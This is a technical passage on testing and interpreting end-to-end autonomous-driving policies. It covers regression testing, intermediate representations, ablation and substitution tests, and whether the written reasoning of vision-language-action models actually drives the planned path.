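In the worked example, the release team needs to look at all 49 broken scenarios, because hitting a pedestrian is much worse than waiting too long at a junction, and several failures may share a feature, such as dusk or a large vehicle. *ContinualDrive* recommends comparing every update with the version in service and checking whether it breaks more scenarios than a change of random seed would. The benchmark's rules also base the decision on closed-loop results and keep one group of scenarios out of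 the update training to reveal unexpected damage.

If developers could tell which cases were most likely to break, they could save effort by testing only those. For language models, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that predicts this in general.

A finite test suite will still miss some new faults. If an update breaks the policy's behaviour in one situation in 100,000, a test of 10,000 randomly chosen scenarios has about a 90% chance of missing the fault, since (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.90. A fleet that meets ten million situations a week would encounter the fault about 100 times a week.

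Engineers select test scenarios deliberately rather than at random, but selecting difficult ones helps only if they know what makes a scenario difficult. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) examined failures of Apollo, a modular driving system. The failures rarely came from one extreme factor, such as a very short time to collision. More often, they came from particular combinations of distances and speeds that each looked harmless on their own. Ten factors with five possible values each give almost 9.8 million combinations. Testers can also miss a shrinking safety margin if they record only whether the car passed. A car that used to clear the van by two seconds and now clears it by half a second may pass both times.

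### Hand-written software breaks too

Apollo's failures show that neither a modular design nor hand-written rules prevent such problems. *Why Feature Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems* (Vogelsang and Fuhrmann, 2017) analysed the driving dynamics and driver assistance software of a future BMW and found 1,451 dependencies between its 94 features. Only nine features were independent of all the others. BMW's experts reviewed 100 of the dependencies and had not known about 58 of them.

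Some dependencies are dangerous. Cruise control and emergency braking both operate the brakes, so a car may crash if the cruise control's command overrides the emergency one. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) reports a search for such conflicts in two industrial systems with only four features each. The engineers had already dealt with the conflicts they knew about, but the search found an average of 5.9 more in one system and 7.2 in the other.

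It can also be hard to say which module caused a crash. *MoDitector* (2025) reports that in most of the collisions that two existing test methods produced, several modules had made errors beforehand.

Waymo's complaint about "modular spaghetti" fits this evidence. The company now prefers a few large models in which data, rather than "brittle human priors", determines what is relevant. However, it gives no figures on how often changes caused new faults under either design.

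The advantage of hand-written software is that engineers can trace its dependencies. Vogelsang and Fuhrmann's tool extracted all 1,451 dependencies in about three seconds on an ordinary laptop. *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how engineers can use this knowledge. One rule lets the cruise control act when the car ahead is faster. The next makes the car obey the speed limit near a sign. If the system checks the cruise control rule first, it may follow a speeding driver and never reach the speed limit rule.

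Swapping the two rules fixes this. The swap changes the system's choice only when both rules apply, which means the car is over the limit, close to a sign and slower than the car ahead. An engineer can work out this exact condition, but nobody can write down such a condition for a change to a network's weights.

The engineer still has to test the swap, because a different choice at one moment changes the car's speed and position at the next, when other rules may apply. The researchers' automatic repair tool, which checks its changes in simulation, took an average of five hours to repair one industrial system and eleven to repair another. The engineers could understand the patches but said they could not have written them from their own expertise alone.

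## What do intermediate representations let engineers see and change?

An engineer who swaps two hand-written rules can work out exactly when the swap will change what the car does. Some designers of learned policies try to keep part of this advantage by making some of the network's intermediate representations readable. An intermediate representation is anything the system computes between the sensor input and the plan. It is readable if people can interpret it, like a map of the lanes, and latent if it is only a vector of numbers. Which representations a design makes readable determines which faults engineers can find and which they can correct.

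### The scene from above

Many readable representations are maps of the car's surroundings as seen from above. *ST-P3*, by Hu, Chen and colleagues, describes a system that builds such maps from camera images alone. It estimates how far away each part of an image is to place the image's features in three-dimensional space. It then shifts the features from the past second to match the car's current position and flattens all the features into a grid. It uses the grid to predict the next two seconds, and separate output layers, called heads, decode maps of vehicles, pedestrians, lanes and drivable area.

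The planner generates many paths that a car could physically drive and gives each one a score with three parts, where a lower total is better. The safety part rises if the path crosses or comes too close to occupied space on the decoded maps. A learned part covers dangers that nobody thought to list. The last part penalises uncomfortable driving and rewards progress. The planner picks the path with the lowest total, and a small network then adjusts that path using features from the front camera.

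If the car drives towards a pedestrian, an engineer can open the pedestrian map and see whether the person is on it. But these maps contain many errors. On nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving, the overlap between ST-P3's map and the true one was 76.0% for drivable area, 40.1% for vehicles and 14.5% for pedestrians. Small objects tend to score lower on this measure because a slight shift removes most of the overlap. Even so, the pedestrian map would contain many errors unrelated to the failure under investigation.

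UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, has more stages. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls UniAD a conceptual turning point because it organises every stage around the final plan. One module tracks road users, another maps the road, a third forecasts how each road user will move, and a fourth predicts which cells of a grid will be occupied. The modules pass information to each other through queries. Each query is a vector of 256 numbers that represents something like a car or a lane. An engineer can decode a query into a box or a forecast path, but the later modules use the vector itself.

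UniAD's planner first produces a three-second path from the query for the car itself, the driving command and the features of the top-down grid. A final step then moves this path away from cells that the occupancy module expects to be full. It looks for the path that minimises

1 × (distance from the original path) + 5 × (closeness to occupied cells)

Engineers can change the values 1 and 5 without retraining anything. In tests on recorded drives, the step reduced the share of plans that led to a collision within three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%, but it also moved the plans slightly further from what the human driver did.

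### A cost for every place

The Neural Motion Planner, first presented in 2019, lets engineers read the costs it uses for planning. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that takes in laser scans and a detailed road map. It outputs boxes around vehicles, with forecasts of where they will go, and seven cost maps at half-second intervals, which give every place around the car a cost between −1000 and 1000.

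To evaluate a path, the planner looks up where the car would be at each time t, reads the cost of that place from the map for that time, and adds up the results:

cost of path s = Σₜ cₜ(sₜ)

Suppose there are only three maps, and the car can turn left in front of a van or wait. Turning gets a penalty of 10 on the first map, 20 on the second and 300 on the third, where the car would be in the van's lane, for a total of 330. Waiting gets 10 + 40 + 40 = 90, so the car waits. If the third map gave the van's lane a penalty of only 30, the total for turning would be 60 and the car would turn. An engineer could trace that mistake to the penalty for one place at one moment.

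Nobody can label the correct cost of every place, so the network learns by comparing paths. Training pushes the cost of the human driver's path below the costs of sampled alternatives. The required gap grows with an alternative's distance from the human path, and a penalty widens it further if the alternative runs a red light or hits something. Engineers can use this penalty to put a rule into the training. With the penalty, 0.78% of plans led to a collision within three seconds, compared with 1.40% without it. When Zeng and colleagues kept the method of generating candidate paths but replaced the learned costs with hand-written ones, the figure was 2.21%.

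A cost map shows which places the policy avoids, but not why. Chen and colleagues point out that the Neural Motion Planner detects objects and produces costs without directly linking the two. It could therefore draw a correct box around the van and still give the van's lane a low cost. Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020), in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, made this link by explicitly using the predicted map of occupied space as a planning cost.

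### Separate scores for each path

Hydra-MDP, the scoring model that won the 2024 NAVSIM competition, attaches its readable numbers to whole paths. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, grouped 700,000 recorded paths into 8,192 typical ones. For every training scene, a simulation that knew the true position of everything worked out how each of these paths would turn out. Separate heads then learned to predict the five terms of the PDMS from sensor data: collisions (NC), staying on the road (DAC), time-to-collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress (EP). Another head estimates how closely the path resembles human driving. The car takes the path with the lowest cost:

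cost = −[w₁ log S(human) + w₂ log S(NC) + w₃ log S(DAC) + w₄ log(5·S(TTC) + 2·S(C) + 5·S(EP))]

Each S is a predicted score between 0 and 1. Because of the logarithm, the cost rises steeply as a score approaches 0. If w₂ is 1, a collision score of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the cost, and a score of 0.01 adds 4.6.

The developers can set the four weights, w₁ to w₄, after training. Tuning them raised the model's average score from 83.0 to 85.7, mainly because it stayed on the road more often (96.1, up from 91.7), and none of the other averages fell. The averages don't show how many individual scenes got worse. These scores aren't comparable with the PDMS values given earlier, since TransFuser gets 78.0 here rather than 84.0. Keeping the scores separate also seems to improve the driving, because a version that learned the overall score directly reached only 80.2.

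The planner can only select a path that is on its list, however good the scores are. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor called GTRS, which adds 100 paths generated for the current scene to the fixed 8,192. On Navhard, a more difficult NAVSIM test, choosing one of the generated paths at random gave an EPDMS of 25.6, while using a trained scorer to choose among generated paths gave 36.7. A system of this kind can therefore fail because it has no safe candidate or because it scores a safe one badly. An engineer can tell which happened by searching the list for a safe path.

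*SparseDriveV2* describes a planner that first scores geometric paths and speed profiles separately, then scores the best combinations. If the car turns in front of the van, these early scores could help an engineer see whether the planner chose a bad path or a good path at the wrong speed.

### Commands as a control

A policy that only imitates human drivers follows the road, but nobody can tell it which way to turn at a junction. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, solved this by giving the network a command, such as "turn right at the next intersection", along with the camera image. In tests, a simulated vehicle and a one-fifth-scale robotic truck both followed the commands while steering by camera.

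*Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (2019) notes that a network often ignores a driving command that is simply fed in next to the image. ST-P3 makes the command harder to ignore by using it as a filter, so that after "turn left" its planner only considers paths that turn left. UniAD turns the command into a learned vector, and Hu and colleagues show it planning very different paths at two consecutive moments when it received different commands.

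Commands can also affect what a system needs to perceive, since a red light for the left-turn lane doesn't matter to a car going straight. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems therefore gave the commands to a network that predicts a few readable quantities, including the distance to the vehicle ahead and whether a relevant light is red.

A command gives people control over the route and very little else. If the car turns left too early, they can't correct the timing with another command, because "turn left" was already correct and none of the usual commands means "turn left, but after the van".

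### Waymo's combination

The parts of Waymo's driving model pass latent embeddings to each other, and the model also produces readable representations of objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout, which Waymo calls "materialized" representations. Waymo says these make it possible to check the car's plans as it drives, run large simulations efficiently, and give verifiable feedback during training and evaluation.

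Waymo keeps the embeddings because it doesn't believe a readable list can hold everything that matters. Its co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that nobody can "just enumerate a set of variables" sufficient for good driving. In early self-driving systems, a programmer might have chosen to record a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its indicator was on. Waymo now probably represents each object by a learned vector, according to Understanding AI, and a pedestrian's vector might include the position of the head, arms and legs. A turned head can mean that someone is about to cross, but an engineer could not read this from a list of objects.

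Engineers can also use the readable part for experiments. Waymo's simulator can generate artificial camera and lidar data from a structured description of a scene, in which engineers can specify the weather, time of day, other road users and traffic lights. They can change one thing in the description and run the whole system again. Waymo hasn't published figures on how often engineers have found the cause of a fault by using its readable outputs.

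### Tracing a missed pedestrian

Suppose a car turns left into a side street and fails to brake for a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. Its driving system has three stages: perception maps the current scene, prediction extends that map over the next three seconds, and a planner scores candidate paths. To find the fault, an engineer first replays the recording and confirms that the system still plans the same path.

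The next step is to inspect each stage's output. The perception map places the pedestrian correctly at the kerb. The forecast has her standing still for three seconds, although she actually walked. The planner gave the turn a low collision risk. The error seems to be in the prediction, but the planner might have turned even with a correct forecast, perhaps because it gives too little weight to pedestrians.

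The engineer can find the faulty stage by replacing each stage's output with the true value and rerunning the stages after it. The true values come from a simulator or from people who label the recording. When the engineer replaces perception's output with the true map of the present, the car still turns. When the engineer then replaces the forecast with the pedestrian's real movement, the car waits, so prediction needs the repair.

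Other results would have pointed to other repairs:

| Change that first makes the car wait | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| True map of the present | Perception missed or misplaced the pedestrian | Retrain perception with more labelled examples of such pedestrians |
| True forecast | Prediction had her standing still | Retrain prediction with examples of people starting to walk |
| A waiting path added to the candidates | The planner had no safe option | Extend the list or improve the path generator |
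| True collision risk for each path | The planner underestimated the danger | Retrain the part that estimates risk |
| A higher weight on collision risk | The estimates were right but counted for too little | Change the weight |

Replacing a stage's output with true values can mislead engineers in two ways. First, more than one stage may be wrong, as in most of the Apollo collisions that *MoDitector* examined. The true forecast can then make the car wait even though perception also needs repair, so the engineer should inspect every stage as well as replacing its output. Second, a planner that has learned to compensate for perception errors may do worse with true values, and so look faulty when it has only adapted to its usual input.

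The test is also unreliable if information can bypass the stage that the engineer replaced. UniAD's planner reads the features of the top-down grid directly, so correcting the list of tracked objects changes only part of what it receives. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the tracker missed two vehicles, one of them approaching a junction at high speed, but the planner still gave a lot of weight to the parts of the grid where they were. The bypass helped in this case, but it also means that an object missing from the readable output can still affect the decision.

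Latent vectors are even harder, because nobody can write down the "true" 256 numbers for a pedestrian. Engineers can vary the simulated scene instead, but that doesn't isolate a single stage.

A substitution test of perception has to give the true object positions to the same planner, so benchmark scores from different systems can't replace it. On Navhard, a rule-based planner that receives the true positions of all objects scores 51.3, and the best combination of GTRS models, which relies on camera images, scores 49.4. The two systems also plan differently, so the gap of about two points doesn't measure how much perception errors lower GTRS's score. The 51.3 does show that perfect perception still leaves plenty of room for bad plans.

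### Editing a cost

If the scores are right and only the balance between them is wrong, the repair can be as small as changing one number. Suppose a planner picks the option with the lowest cost, where

cost = a × collision risk + 2 × lost progress

and a is 1. On a country road, the car overtakes a slow vehicle when its developers would rather it stayed behind. They raise a to 2. The table shows what this does there and in a street where a parked van blocks part of the lane.

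| Scene | Option | Collision risk | Lost progress | Cost if a = 1 | Cost if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow vehicle | Overtake | 0.4 | 0 | **0.40** | 0.80 |
| Slow vehicle | Follow | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | **0.60** |
| Parked van | Pass | 0.25 | 0 | **0.25** | 0.50 |
| Parked van | Wait | 0 | 0.2 | 0.40 | **0.40** |

The car now follows the slow vehicle, as the developers wanted, but it also waits behind a van that isn't going to move. A readable cost hasn't prevented the side effect. It does allow the developers to calculate it before they release the change. The riskier option wins as long as a times the extra risk is less than twice the progress saved, so the decision changes at

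a = 2 × progress saved / extra risk

For overtaking, this is 2 × 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 1.33, and for passing the van it is 2 × 0.2 / 0.25 = 1.6. Any value in between, such as 1.5, makes the car follow the slow vehicle and still pass the van. If the developers have stored the scores for 100,000 recorded scenes, they don't need to run the network again to list every decision that a new value would change.

Sometimes no value of a works. If passing the van had a risk of 0.35, the car would stop passing it once a exceeded 1.14, but would keep overtaking in the other scene until a reached 1.33. The developers would then have to give the formula a variable that distinguishes the two scenes, such as whether the vehicle ahead is parked.

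The calculation covers only the first changed decision in each scene, so the developers still need closed-loop tests. It also assumes that the scores are correct. If the real risk of overtaking was 0.7 and the network estimated 0.4, the car would have stayed behind at a = 1 with the true risk, so the fault is in the estimate, not the formula. Raising a would hide the bad estimate and change decisions elsewhere.

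In a real case of bad balance, UniAD was too cautious about an oncoming vehicle in a dark, narrow street. Hu and colleagues suggest that a smaller weight on collisions in the training loss might help. That weight has no direct effect on a finished model, so changing it requires retraining, and nobody can list in advance which decisions retraining will affect. The multiplier of 5 in UniAD's final step is more like *a* in the example, because it acts directly on the path while the car is driving.

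### What the representation leaves out

Engineers can inspect and edit only what the representation includes. ST-P3's maps don't include traffic lights. Information about the lights reaches the plan through latent front-camera features, which a small network uses to adjust the chosen path at the end. If the car runs a red light, an engineer may find that all four maps are correct and the lowest-cost path was selected. There is no traffic-light cost to raise, so the engineer can only examine the small network.

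The Neural Motion Planner has a similar gap, because its detector draws boxes only around vehicles. When the planner fails to stop for a pedestrian, the lack of a box around her doesn't help explain why. An engineer may notice that the planner assigned a low cost to the place where she stood, but can't tell from this whether the network missed her or detected her and didn't treat her as an obstacle.

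Developers can extend the vocabulary once they know what is missing. None of Hydra-MDP's original rule-based scores covered traffic lights, so running a red light did not lower them. Its successor, described in *Hydra-MDP++* (2025), also learns from rule-based assessments of traffic-light compliance, lane keeping and a broader measure of comfort. Each addition requires a rule or labels to learn from and a new round of training, which may change other behaviour. Developers also tend to discover what is missing through failures, so a readable representation is least helpful the first time a new kind of failure occurs.

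### Retraining one part

Most of the repairs in the pedestrian example involve retraining a single stage. This is a smaller change than retraining the whole policy, but the later stages learned to work with the old stage's output. Even improving that stage can therefore make the later ones perform worse, as with the depth networks in *Fixes That Fail*.

When the parts train together, later stages also influence earlier ones. Hu and colleagues trained versions of UniAD with different sets of modules. The tracker's overall accuracy hardly changed, staying between 0.348 and 0.366 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the number of times it confused one road user with another ranged from 641 to 1,057. An engineer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this variation, though some of it may be chance, since the comparison doesn't include repeated runs.

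Freezing the other modules while retraining one limits side effects, and the structure of the system shows how far a change can spread. In UniAD, the occupancy module's predictions affect the plan only in the final step, which moves the path away from occupied cells. If engineers retrain only this module, the path before that step stays exactly the same, and they can compare the adjustments from before and after retraining. Retraining the tracker is riskier, because its queries feed the forecasts, the occupancy predictions and the planner, and one of those queries represents the car itself.

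## Do the readable outputs determine what the car does?

Correcting a readable output improves the driving only if the plan depends on that output, and in some designs it doesn't. The screen in a car can show every pedestrian in the right place while the planner works from other data, so editing what the screen shows would not change how the car drives.

### Bottlenecks and side outputs

A readable representation is a bottleneck if all the information that reaches the planner passes through it. It is a side output if the network decodes it for display or training while the planner uses other activations.

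```
Bottleneck:    images → features → object map → planner → path

Side output:   images → features → planner → path
                           └→ object map → screen
```

Suppose the object map lacks a pedestrian and an engineer adds her by hand. With a bottleneck, the planner receives the corrected map, and the car may now wait. With a side output, the planner doesn't use the map, so the path would stay the same even if the engineer erased the whole map. To change the path, the engineer would have to edit the latent features, for instance using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as features people may be able to name.

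A side output can still help with diagnosis, because the map and the plan come from the same features. If the pedestrian is missing from the map, the features may not represent her at all. If she is on the map, the features represent her, but the planner may not have used that information.

Side outputs also affect training. Training to reduce errors in the map pushes the shared features to represent pedestrians. Leaving the map out of training therefore produces a different policy, although switching it off afterwards doesn't change the policy.

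Many systems contain both bottlenecks and side outputs. In the Neural Motion Planner, the cost maps are a bottleneck and the boxes around vehicles are a side output. UniAD's list of tracked objects is only a partial bottleneck, because some information reaches the planner without passing through it.

### Heads that can be switched off

*PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) compared connecting the modules of systems like UniAD in sequence, in parallel, and in mixtures of the two. Every arrangement achieved top planning results, even when the planner received only the features of the top-down grid and a driving command.

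The final design, also called PARA-Drive, puts the planner alongside the heads that output maps, forecasts and estimates of occupied space. All the heads train together, so they all shape the shared features. While the car is driving, operators can switch off the readable heads to save computing time without changing the car's path, because the planner doesn't use their outputs.

On recorded drives from nuScenes, PARA-Drive's paths were up to 28.8% closer to the human driver's than those of earlier systems, and its collision rate was up to 43.3% lower. But when Weng and colleagues trained it without the mapping head, the planned path could run off the lane or the road, even where the distance and collision figures hardly changed.

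They describe the design as faster "without compromising on interpretability or safety". Engineers can switch on the heads and inspect the maps, but can't use them to correct the car's path. *DriveTransformer* (2025) also objects that the experiments were all open-loop.

*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) reports that a driving system can maintain its closed-loop performance after selected modules are removed. However, several prediction modules in that design feed the planner, so a module that developers can remove without harm is redundant rather than disconnected.

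### Changing a component and measuring the plan

An architecture diagram shows which inputs a planner could use, but some of them may have almost no effect on the plan. Engineers can measure an input's effect by deleting it, or replacing it with a different plausible value, and checking how the plan changes. They can also retrain the policy without the input, but this only tests whether a policy can learn to manage without it.

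Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, ran such tests on a policy they had built for the simulator CARLA. Its planner received top-down features computed from cameras and lidar. It also received readable inputs, including a map, a list of obstacles, the state of traffic lights, the car's speed, a target point and a detailed route. These came straight from the simulator, so they contained no perception errors. Each test set one input to zero, let the policy drive and measured its driving score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by a factor that falls with each collision or traffic violation.

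| Input set to zero | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.30 | 99.26% |
| Detailed route | 20.64 | 29.03% |
| Target point | 32.64 | 47.47% |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 | 81.60% |
| Top-down features | 51.66 | 80.82% |
| Current speed | 88.61 | 93.36% |
| Map | 94.55 | 99.78% |
| Obstacle list | 94.86 | 98.43% |
| Stop signs | 94.91 | 99.25% |
| Driving command | 96.61 | 99.11% |

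The first score matches the one the researchers report for 32 routes of just 70 metres each, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

Deleting the obstacle list made almost no difference to how the car drove, probably because the top-down features also show obstacles. Masking parts of those features while leaving the readable inputs intact made the car more likely to hit obstacles and run red lights. Correcting an error in the obstacle list would therefore probably have very little effect. But deleting one input at a time can't show that a policy ignores obstacles, because it may get the same information from another input.

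The traffic light's state worked more like a control over the car. When Li and colleagues changed it from green to red in the readable input, the car braked before the stop line.

Tests on the target point show why it is worth replacing an input as well as deleting it. Setting the target point to zero ruined the driving, but moving it elsewhere did not greatly change where the car went. The car followed the target point only when the researchers moved the detailed route as well, and it then did so even in the wrong direction or towards the edge of the road.

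Setting an input to zero can also give the policy false information instead of removing information. With its speed input fixed at zero, the car crept forward as if it had just started moving. This network was trained with randomly masked inputs, which should make zeros more familiar to it, but a policy trained without such masking might fail simply because it had never received a zero there.

### Driving on ego status

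Similar tests have shown that a policy can do well on some benchmarks without perceiving its surroundings. Zhai and colleagues (2023) and Zhiqi Li and colleagues (2024) found that ego status alone can be enough for good open-loop results on nuScenes. Most of the recorded driving goes straight ahead, so a network can come close to the human path by extending the car's current motion.

Weng and colleagues rebuilt AD-MLP, the perception-free network from the 2023 work, and compared it with UniAD. AD-MLP stayed closer to the human path (0.56 metres away on average, against 0.83) and had half the collision rate (0.20% against 0.40%). In the 686 moments when the car had to turn or change lanes, AD-MLP was still slightly closer to the human path (0.94 metres against 0.99), but its collision rate was 0.94%, against 0.15% for UniAD. These rates reflect few collisions, but the contrast shows that distance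 from the human path is a poor measure of whether a policy reacts to traffic.

The older collision figures were also flawed. One common method ignored the direction the car was facing and divided the road into half-metre cells. By that method, the human drivers' paths had a collision rate of 0.38%, although the drivers hadn't hit anything.

The shortcut works less well on later benchmarks. On NAVSIM, which doesn't reward closeness to the human path, the network without images scores well below TransFuser. Closed-loop tests such as Bench2Drive should be even harder for a policy that only extends the car's own motion.

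But a closed-loop test doesn't always expose the shortcut. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained vision-language models on about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a collection of real drives that comes with a simulator. The models received camera images and a text with the car's speed, past motion and navigation goal. In closed-loop tests over three seconds, a version that wrote out its reasoning before planning scored 92.38, while a version with no images and no reasoning scored 92.54.

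When the researchers instead removed the text about the car's motion and goal, the version with images and reasoning fell to 79.19 in the closed-loop test and from 92.56 to 54.56 in the open-loop test. The models clearly relied on that text. But because a blind policy does this well on the benchmark, a good score can't show that any other policy uses its cameras.

### Written reasoning as a readable output

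Vision-language-action models such as Alpamayo-R1 write a reason before they plan a path. The part of Alpamayo-R1 that generates the path receives this text along with the processed camera images and the car's recent motion, so information can reach the path without passing through the text. If the model writes that it will yield to a pedestrian and the car slows down, the cause may be the text, the pedestrian in the images, or the fact that the car was already braking.

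*Alpamayo-R1* describes a program that checks whether text and path agree. The program converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended manoeuvre from the text. The score is 1 if the two match in both speed and direction, and 0 if they don't or if the program can't identify an intention.

A version with 0.5 billion weights, trained only on demonstrations, scored 0.62 on average for agreement between its written reasoning and its path. NVIDIA's researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that another AI model graded highly. The grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement fell to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised it to 0.85 and kept the grade at 4.5.

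The reward makes contradictions rarer, but it doesn't measure whether the text determines the path. A model could satisfy it by working out the path from the images and writing text that fits. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) argues formally that a path that comes from the reasoning must be consistent with it, but that consistent text can also accompany a path the network computed some other way.

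They also distinguish faithful reasoning from reasoning that merely improves performance. Alpamayo-R1's reasoning seems to improve its driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for a version trained to produce only paths. But the reasoning may still be unfaithful, because learning to write reasons may improve the network's internal features, as the mapping head did in PARA-Drive.

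### Does the text cause the path?

A more direct test is to edit a model's reasoning and let it plan again. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. They rewrote the decision in the text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", inserted a decision from another scene, or deleted the text. Since a model may react to any change in wording, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and calculated

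effect of an edit = shift in the path after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

The shift is the average distance between the new path and the original one. For comparison, the researchers also blanked out the cameras. With Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of Alpamayo-R1, rewriting the decision shifted the path by 0.64 metres and blanking the cameras shifted it by 3.28 metres, so the edit had 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. The table gives these percentages for three models on recorded driving events. It also shows how often the path ended on the model's stated side, when there was one.

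| Model | Path matches stated left or right | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Text deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 10% | 4% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 15% | 2% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 19% | 14% | 0.2% |

AutoVLA's text usually matches its path, but the path depends more on whether there is any text than on what the text contains. Judging the model only by how often the two match would therefore overestimate the influence of its stated reasons. Alpamayo-1.5's path depends more on the content of its text, but deleting the text leaves the path almost unchanged, so the model hardly needs its stated reasons to plan.

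The low match rates for the two Alpamayo models may understate the real agreement, because Manalu and colleagues determined the direction from where the path ended, and a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. The edits also have a limitation, because a rewritten decision contradicts the images, and a safe policy should give the images more weight than a wrong sentence. A small effect is therefore not a fault in itself, but it means that engineers can't rely on the text to control the car.

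The researchers also edited the images to remove an object that the model had named as its reason. The new text consistently left out the object, so the text did depend on the scene. But the new path didn't always follow the manoeuvre that the text described.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. When Song and colleagues replaced the decision in a model's reasoning with an incompatible one, its open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. They also mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the model still wrote a correct argument for the original direction, then planned a path in the opposite direction.

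*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with questions about what was influencing the car in a scene, such as whether it would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The models' accuracy on these questions barely correlated with the accuracy of their planned paths (r = −0.1). This suggests that explaining a scene and driving through it are separate skills, although comparing models doesn't show whether any one of them uses its own text to plan its path. In a further test, contradictory reasoning didn't change Alpamayo-1.5's path, but the test covered only one scene, so the average effect that Manalu and colleagues measured is better evidence.

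Developers can train for more consistency than Alpamayo-R1's check requires. Foutter and colleagues trained a second model to check five links, including whether the description fits the images, whether the stated reason follows from the description, and whether the path fits the reason, and used the results as a reward. After this training, 61.4% of the outputs on about 20,000 German driving scenes were consistent throughout, compared with 43.4% after training for path accuracy alone. The average distance from the human path rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres.

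They then added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes, and counted how often a model both recognised the hazard in its text and planned a suitable response because of it. Their model did this in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6%, a difference of about two scenes. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist but steered without slowing down.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, argues that reasoning should constrain, guide or verify an action rather than just accompany it. Some developers are moving away from written reasoning. *LaST-VLA* (2026) cites findings that it can make planning worse in some scenarios, and presents a model that reasons in latent vectors instead of text. This removes the risk of a misleading written explanation, but it also leaves people with no explanation to read.

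### Attention and saliency maps

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. A common method calculates how much the planned path would change if the features at each location changed slightly. Attention maps show how much weight the network gives to each part of its input when it combines information. Both can reveal that a policy is focusing on something irrelevant, such as an advertisement beside the road.

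Heat maps show which parts of an image a network responds to, but not what it infers from them. Before a left turn, an oncoming van may light up on the map because the network has judged it too close, or because it has wrongly predicted that the van will turn off. The car would wait in the first case and pull out in the second, but an engineer would see the same bright patch in both.

A policy can be highly sensitive to an input that matters little for the drive as a whole. Li and colleagues found that their policy became more sensitive to stop signs at junctions and to the map in turns, but deleting either input changed the driving score by less than one point.

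Attention weights can be misleading in the same way. In the final layer of one model that Song and colleagues trained, 19% of the attention during planning went to the written reasoning and 2% to the images. But in their replacement test on a closely related model, an incompatible decision barely changed the score, so the attention to the reasoning may not mean that it substantially influenced the path.

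## What do readable representations cost?

In a bottleneck design, the readable output influences how the car drives because it is the planner's only input. Critics call such designs inefficient, but the word covers four drawbacks, and a design can have one without the others. A fixed interface may leave out something the planner needs, errors in one stage may spread to the next, people may have to label the training data, and the car's computer may have to run more computation.

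### What a fixed interface leaves out

*A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), the transcript of a conference talk by Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy, describes two videos of birds on the road. In one, the car waits for the last chicken of a group to cross, and in the other, it backs up and drives around some resting geese. An object list with each bird's type, position and speed could look almost the same in both cases, because a hesitating chicken and a resting goose are both standing still. Elluswamy called the usual interface between perception and planning "very ill-defined" and said it could lose critical information.

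Mobileye's driving systems use a readable description of road users, lanes and obstacles. In *Autonomous decisions*, the company's critique of end-to-end driving, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) accept that such a description may not be rich enough to reflect reality fully. They add that engineers can reduce this loss of information with an extra subsystem that bypasses the description.

Removing information that seems unimportant can make a driving policy worse. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with DrivoR, the camera-based policy from *Driving on Registers*. The researchers weakened each patch of the camera image according to how much of it showed sky, plants or buildings. The score on Navhard, the more difficult NAVSIM test, fell from 46.3 to 42.9, even though they had trained the policy on images altered in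 the same way. Weakening the patches at a late layer instead lowered the score by only about one point, which is within the usual variation between runs. The early layers apparently use the background to interpret the rest of the scene.

Reducing an interface's size does much less damage by itself. DrivoR normally compresses about 16,000 vectors from its four cameras into 64 before it plans. *Driving on Registers* reports a PDMS of 90.2 without this compression and 90.0 with it. The 64 vectors still contain about 25,000 numbers, far more than a typical object list, and training determines what they hold. The loss at an interface therefore seems to depend more on whether its contents are learned or specified by people than on its size.

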